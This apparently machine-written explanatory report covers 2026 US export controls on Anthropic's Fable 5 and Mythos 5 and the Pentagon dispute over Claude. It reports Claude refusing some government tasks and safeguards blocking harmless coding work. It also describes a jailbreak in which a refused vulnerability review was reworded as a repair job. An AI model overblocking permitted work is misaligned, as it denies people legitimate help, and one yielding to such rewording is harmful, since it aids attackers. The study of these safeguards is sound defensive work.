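# Government limits on frontier AI capabilities that their developers consider essential

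## What is being limited, and who does the limiting

A company may say that people urgently need what its AI model can do, while a government wants to keep the model from them because the same ability could do serious harm. For most of the short history of commercial AI, companies decided whether to release such models. Governments began to take part in these decisions in 2026. That June, the US Commerce Department forced two models from the developer Anthropic offline for 18 days, and the White House asked a competitor, OpenAI, to release GPT-5.6 only to customers whom officials had approved.

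Both companies build *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models of their time. A single model drafts contracts, explains chemistry and finds faults in software, and these skills draw on each other. A government that wants to keep a model from helping hackers can therefore rarely do so without affecting the model's other uses.

*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Dozens of companies can already be using a model that the press describes as unreleased. A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks harmful use. Many safeguards are classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past the safeguards, such as splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. A narrow jailbreak works for a few forbidden tasks and a universal one works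 for most of them, so an official who learns of a jailbreak still has to find out how broadly it works.

A *trusted partner* is an organisation allowed to use a model before, or instead of, the general public. Either the developer or the government can pick the partners. An *overseer* is a body outside the developer that can restrict a capability or press the developer to hold it back. A *limit* is any such outside restriction, from a total stop to a duty to report.

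### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Much of the argument in 2026 concerned one family of models. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux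 kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control.

Those examples are solid because the software's maintainers have patched the flaws, but the total of "thousands" is Anthropic's own count. For many of the unpatched flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, which lets outsiders check later that it had the details. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an anonymous Trump administration official accused the company of "fear tactics". The official was questioning Anthropic's motive, and also thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every frontier model.

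Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected models of similar skill to spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and it wanted defenders to fix vulnerabilities first.

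The arguments for restricting Mythos Preview and for needing it both rest on the claim that it can break into most of the world's software. If it can, it is dangerous in an attacker's hands, and a bank or a power company has good reason to want it. Better evidence of this ability therefore strengthens both arguments.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes as updates of Mythos Preview. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone. When a user asks it for certain kinds of help with cyber operations, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged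 in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Glasswing and in collaboration with the US government.

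Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so a member of the public who gets past Fable 5's safeguards gains some of the capability that Anthropic meant to reserve for the Mythos 5 group. How much they gain depends on the jailbreak.

The arrangement has since become more formal, though Anthropic still runs it. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access, and moved the existing Glasswing members, who had joined by invitation, into a tier named Specialized Access.

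### The overseers

Two parts of the US Commerce Department matter, and they do different work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. It can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the rule. BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes that order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

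The department's other relevant body is a small testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It assesses models for dangerous capabilities but cannot forbid anything. An Associated Press report, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, suggests that the centre was in poor condition in late 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or bury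 inconvenient findings, though the AP had no example of an altered finding. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, a role in assessing frontier AI models. The order requires the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber skill of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, identifies the NSA as the agency that runs the tests. The NSA also has its own use for such models.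 It was using Mythos Preview in the spring, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*.

Two White House offices, one run by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, made the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person, according to the news outlet SAN, citing The Guardian. Neither office issues licences. They can only make requests, but a company that receives one knows that other parts of the government can impose restrictions. An article by lawyers on Mondaq describes the result as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of export controls.

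The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation, but does not license them. Its researchers can report alarming findings to the developer and the public, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The European Commission's AI Office has more power. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and can demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. These orders apply only in that market, so a developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

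### Government limits, self-restraint and demands for fewer limits

In the June suspension, a government limited a developer. Officials wanted fewer people to have a capability that the developer was ready to supply. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview itself. The company was talking to US officials at the time, but it announced the restriction as its own decision and chose the partners. News reports on AI and government tend to group such disputes together, though they have little in common. Because no government imposed the April restriction, Glasswing is not evidence that governments ration AI well or badly.

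Voluntary limits can be hard to tell apart from government ones. A developer that expects an order may hold a model back before the order comes, then describe its caution as voluntary. The distinction still matters because a company can lift its own limit whenever it likes, but not one ordered by the Commerce Department.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon instead wanted fewer limits. It sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that the Pentagon considered those categories vague and wanted assurances that it could use AI systems for any purpose the law allows. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government forbid its contractors and other suppliers to use a company's products.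 Axios also found that OpenAI and Google had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work, though both maintain that their agreements respect the same two limits.

The Pentagon imposed the label under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under the first statute was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but found them irrelevant because the statute concerns "what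 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and that the court also cited times when the model had refused government tasks. Since nearly every AI vendor trains its models and can update them, the refusals must be much of what distinguished Anthropic from other vendors, and Anthropic had resolved those incidents.

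Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider. Their main procedural objection is that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination on March 3, so the reasons came after the decision (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warn that no developer can promise to build safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

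Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, while the rest of the federal government can still buy from the company.

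In this dispute, the government is the party claiming to need the capabilities. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, described the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might block functions the department considers "necessary". Other agencies had different needs. An administration official told Axios in the spring that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, citing the Department of Energy, which was worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid.

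### How US policy changed

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told European leaders at the AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. Sixteen months later, as SAN observes, the same administration was calling AI executives to delay a launch. Axios credits Mythos Preview, which appeared between these events, with leading officials who had wanted Anthropic out of the government to look for a way to bring it back. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the June order as apparently a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models.

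Officials' actions changed more than their stated views. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but the final text rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Tech Policy Press point out in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Ten days after the signing, the administration used export law to impose roughly that kind of requirement on Anthropic.

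Policy then stopped moving towards control. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which he called "self-policing", in which the companies promise internal controls and outside audits. A few days later he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what excessive regulation might cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter also proposes that it examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

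## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other when Fable 5 launched on June 9. Several weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to which Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened such controls when it learned of a customer with Chinese ties, though a source close to Anthropic said the company cut that customer off without any threat.

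Officials still let the launch go ahead. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic claims it had explicit approval. An administration official complained afterwards that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. That is true, and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the possibility at launch. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought somebody eventually would.

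### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and wrote a paper describing a way around some of them. Amazon has not explained why it ran the tests. Anthropic sent a copy of the paper to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, for her opinion, and she has given the fullest public description of it.

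In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The new code presumably let them check that Fable 5 was not just recalling flaws from its training data. They asked the model to review the code for security problems, and it refused. They then reworded the request as an ordinary repair job, and it wrote patches. In several more steps, some manual, the researchers turned its output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

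A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses, as Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). The paper also contained a more worrying result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which made the finding sound milder than it was. Even so, these results fall far short of the chained attacks that had alarmed people about Mythos Preview.

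### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the government heard of it almost by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threaten banks. Jassy spoke to him the same day and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

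An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said instead that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Many summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export order. On the Anthropic source's timeline, that deadline passed almost three hours before the government issued the order.

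In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until the department changed or cancelled it in another letter.

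The order applied to allies as well as adversaries. It also applied inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers employees on work visas, and Anthropic has many such employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that controls of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

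Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the second rule odd, since it concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he feared. Lawyers disagree about whether these powers apply to people who only use a model over the internet.

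Americans could legally have gone on using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic faced prosecution if it served a single foreign user. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, three days after the launch. Even Mythos 5 was hard to keep running, because the organisations using it employ foreigners too. A complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) remarks in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

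### The administration's account and Anthropic's account

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, defended the order on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the jailbreak minor and refused, and that the administration then reluctantly turned to export controls. In his view, Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

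The government's case rests on the risk of worse jailbreaks, not on the Amazon technique being dangerous on its own. Anthropic had called Mythos-level hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and within days of Fable 5's launch outsiders got past some of the safeguards meant to contain those skills. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon paper convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking the dangerous skills were about to follow. If officials believed this, attackers might already have had a worse jailbreak by the time the government saw one and acted.

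Anthropic responded that it built Fable 5's classifiers with a safety margin, meaning that they also block requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches this routine material first and is still some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got into this margin and no further. If so, the jailbreak was poor evidence that worse ones were imminent. The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to require a recall, no developer could release new models, since nobody knows how to make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

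Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic clearly argued that the finding was minor, and repeated this in its public statement that night. Officials who had set a 90-minute deadline could easily have taken that argument as a refusal. Anthropic built a fix over the following two weeks, so its resistance on June 12 does not show that it would never have built one without an order.

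The press also reported reasons for the suspension that had little to do with the jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls.

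What Anthropic could do about the suspension depended on the reason for it. The company could improve a safeguard in response to a jailbreak or check its customer list in response to a suspicious customer, but it could do little to speed up repairs to government systems. Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so Anthropic had to work out from conversations what would get its models restored.

Some people suspected that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a further motive for the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks insisted that the dispute had played no part and called the jailbreak a serious issue that the two sides should be able to resolve easily.

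### What outside experts made of the evidence

Moussouris called the order "misguided". She argued that the researchers had got the model to do what defenders need from it every day, which is to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Her opinion carries some weight because she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and has helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. But Anthropic chose her, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

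Most of the other criticism therefore came from people who had not seen the evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. More than 80 security leaders quickly signed it, and it had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier signed it, as did a former AI officer at the NSA and people working at Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom.

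Stamos and his co-signatories argued that the problem Amazon had flagged also exists in other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cheaper Claude models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed, so the letter cannot be used to judge how serious the jailbreak was. It is better evidence of how working defenders were already using other models, which the signatories knew first-hand.

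The letter's signatories also thought the underlying model was less exceptional than Anthropic claims. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing special only because its safeguards work. If the signatories are right, the government had less to fear from a failure of the safeguards, but Anthropic had also overstated the danger in April.

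Anthropic later reran the tasks from the Amazon paper on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the paper's one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic ran this test itself, but outsiders with access to the paper could repeat it with publicly available models.

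The result undermines the claim that the Amazon researchers had extracted a cyber weapon, but it does not show how far the technique could have gone. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to reveal what a much stronger model would do with harder code and the same rewording. Testing that would have required trying the technique on work that only Mythos-class models can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to those models, but it has not published such tests.

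The comparison with other models could also support more restrictions. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". He concluded that the government should concentrate on improving defences. Jassy, who had also told Bessent that the problem went beyond Anthropic, might have drawn a different conclusion. An administration official told Axios that the government had left other models alone because none of them reached Mythos's level.

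*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, is the closest thing to an expert defence of the order from outside government. It presents the government's case as one of two possible readings. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and on this reading a frontier model is the sort of dual-use product, with both civilian and military value, that they exist to govern. Her argument assumes that officials had concluded a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, so it offers no independent support for that conclusion.

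### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers had reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with current methods. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse, but within days Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging which jailbreaks are dangerous.

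The first concession came on Friday, June 26, in a letter from Lutnick to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Lutnick, who had sent the original order to Amodei, wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) describes the recipients as major companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the two sides had been in intense daily talks since the shutdown.

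Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows that Fable 5 stayed under export controls, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the government was relying on knowing who the users were. Officials could check a list of organisations one by one, but not the general public, so the return of Fable 5 had to depend on its safeguards.

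Anthropic therefore trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon paper. The company says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining few the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which is higher than anything Anthropic claimed.)

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong to say that nobody could fix the behaviour, if blocking it counts as a fix, but she was right about the drawbacks of a fix. Defenders lost some of Fable 5's help with routine repairs. The classifier also took the technique away from attackers, but they could get its known results from Haiku 4.5.

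The Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which appears to refer to both sets. If so, the government's testers thought highly of protections that the government had treated as inadequate on June 12. The only public account of the centre's opinion is a single sentence from Anthropic, which gives no figures.

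On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a Bureau of Industry and Security evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches the wrong people. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the administration's June 2 order had ruled out mandatory approval of AI models.

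According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick said in the June 30 letter that Anthropic had made three commitments: to search for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for its existing and later models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

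Anthropic published a more detailed list of promises the same day. It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, and its engineers will help the partners test them. It will alert officials to significant jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of these promises extend testing arrangements that had been in place with the government for nearly two years.

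### What the government has not disclosed

The government has not published the evidence it acted on. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). By then, the administration had given no official explanation, only posts and anonymous briefings.

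At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the testing centre's job. He did not say what the centre had found, or whether it had finished any analysis before Lutnick signed the letter. The centre could have studied Fable 5 before the launch, but if the Amazon finding first reached the administration through Jassy, officials had about a day to assess it. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also called the controls a step towards objective standards for all frontier models. That was his hope for what would follow the order, and it does not explain what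 standard the government had applied to Fable 5.

Spencer Fane noted on July 17 that the specific terms of the three commitments on which the models returned also remained undisclosed. Anthropic's published promises may be the same commitments in more detail, or there may be other commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls, so Anthropic's customers cannot tell what lapse or change of circumstances would take the models offline again.

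## What it means to call a capability essential

A capability is essential if particular people need it for a particular purpose and the tools they already have are inadequate. On the night Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic objected to the recall of a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company apologised for the disruption but said little about what those people needed Fable 5 for. Its other models stayed available. Losing the newest model is serious for some users and barely noticeable for others.

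Several groups make such *claims of need*. Developers want to earn money from a model and keep up with competitors. Security teams want to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Researchers want to study the model or use it in their science, customers depend on it for their work, and governments want it for their operations. Developers often speak for several of these groups at once.

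Four questions help to test a claim of need:

- Is there a substitute?
- What does each week of waiting cost?
- Who bears that cost?
- Would partial access meet the need?

The substitute for a restricted model is usually the developer's previous model or a competitor's current one, since few users would otherwise have no AI at all. The harm per week matters because many limits are temporary, and 18 days without a model can be anything from an annoyance to a disaster. It also matters whether the harm falls on shareholders, who chose to take a business risk, or on patients whose hospital gets hacked. If access for some users or tasks would be enough, the claim that the capability is essential supports an exception to the limit but gives little reason to lift it altogether.

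### Revenue, customers, research and defence

Developers tell investors that they need a release for the money, but they seldom tell the public. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of possible "material revenue losses" from President Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using its models and from the Pentagon's supply chain designation the same month. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, so the larger worry is that other customers will leave too. The prospectus mentions the June suspension and warns that similar actions could follow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus also says the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

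Companies list many possible risks in prospectuses, so these warnings do not measure a loss. Cancelled contracts and sales figures from before and after the suspension would be better evidence. The suspension may have cost Anthropic less because most subscribers were getting Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, more than half of the 18 days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic would still have lost sales to customers who pay by usage.

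A developer can usually sell older models while a new one is held back, and its shareholders bear most of the cost of the delay. Partial access helps only if the chosen users pay well, and Anthropic had promised its Glasswing partners free usage. Lost revenue becomes a public concern when a limit changes what the whole industry does. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it feared losing billions, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers at home. China has such suppliers, but Europe has no real equivalent.

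Customers' claims are harder to assess because developers tend to make them on the customers' behalf. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic told CNBC that early customers were spending less per task because a more capable model needs fewer attempts. The Next Web noted that nobody had measured this independently. A customer would have a convincing claim if it could show a job that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did badly and Fable 5 did well. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before its suspension. A company that loses a model after a year has a much better case. Partial access does little for customers left off the list, but a few weeks' notice would give them time to switch.

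Researchers need access partly to find out how dangerous a model is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and academics used the model to test new measures of hacking skill, according to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company could have produced this evidence without access to that particular model. But such work involves few people, whom a developer can identify and check, so partial access usually meets the need. Scientists who use AI in their own work have a different case for access, which they could support with experiments that succeed with the new model and fail with the old one. The June order also applied to researchers inside Anthropic, whose use of models to build the next models raises separate problems.

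The defence claim has the most evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is apt because Mozilla would otherwise have used Opus 4.6, although the two versions of Firefox contained different code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

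Anthropic also had outside experts check flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software. The model had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six security firms examined 1,752 of these, with Anthropic handling a few cases itself, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. An attack using such flaws would harm many people who have never heard of the software.

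### The April dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the defence claim conflicted with the government's claim for its own operations. Anthropic wanted to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120, and the White House told the company it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the disagreement on April 29, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

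According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model worse for government users.

The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* reports that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, days earlier. Every new partner adds accounts that somebody could steal or abuse. But the breach happened when very few organisations had access, so a short list of partners does not guarantee security.

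The computing objection came from officials including David Sacks, who believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* notes that the extra capacity would take time to arrive. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson gave no figures. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering a new funding round partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that the officials' concern had some basis.

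The capacity objection would apply equally to a harmless model if the government wanted to use it and computing power was scarce. About 70 organisations wanted Mythos Preview to protect their software, and the government wanted it for its own work. Both needed the same limited supply of computing power, so the White House was competing for that supply as well as acting as an overseer.

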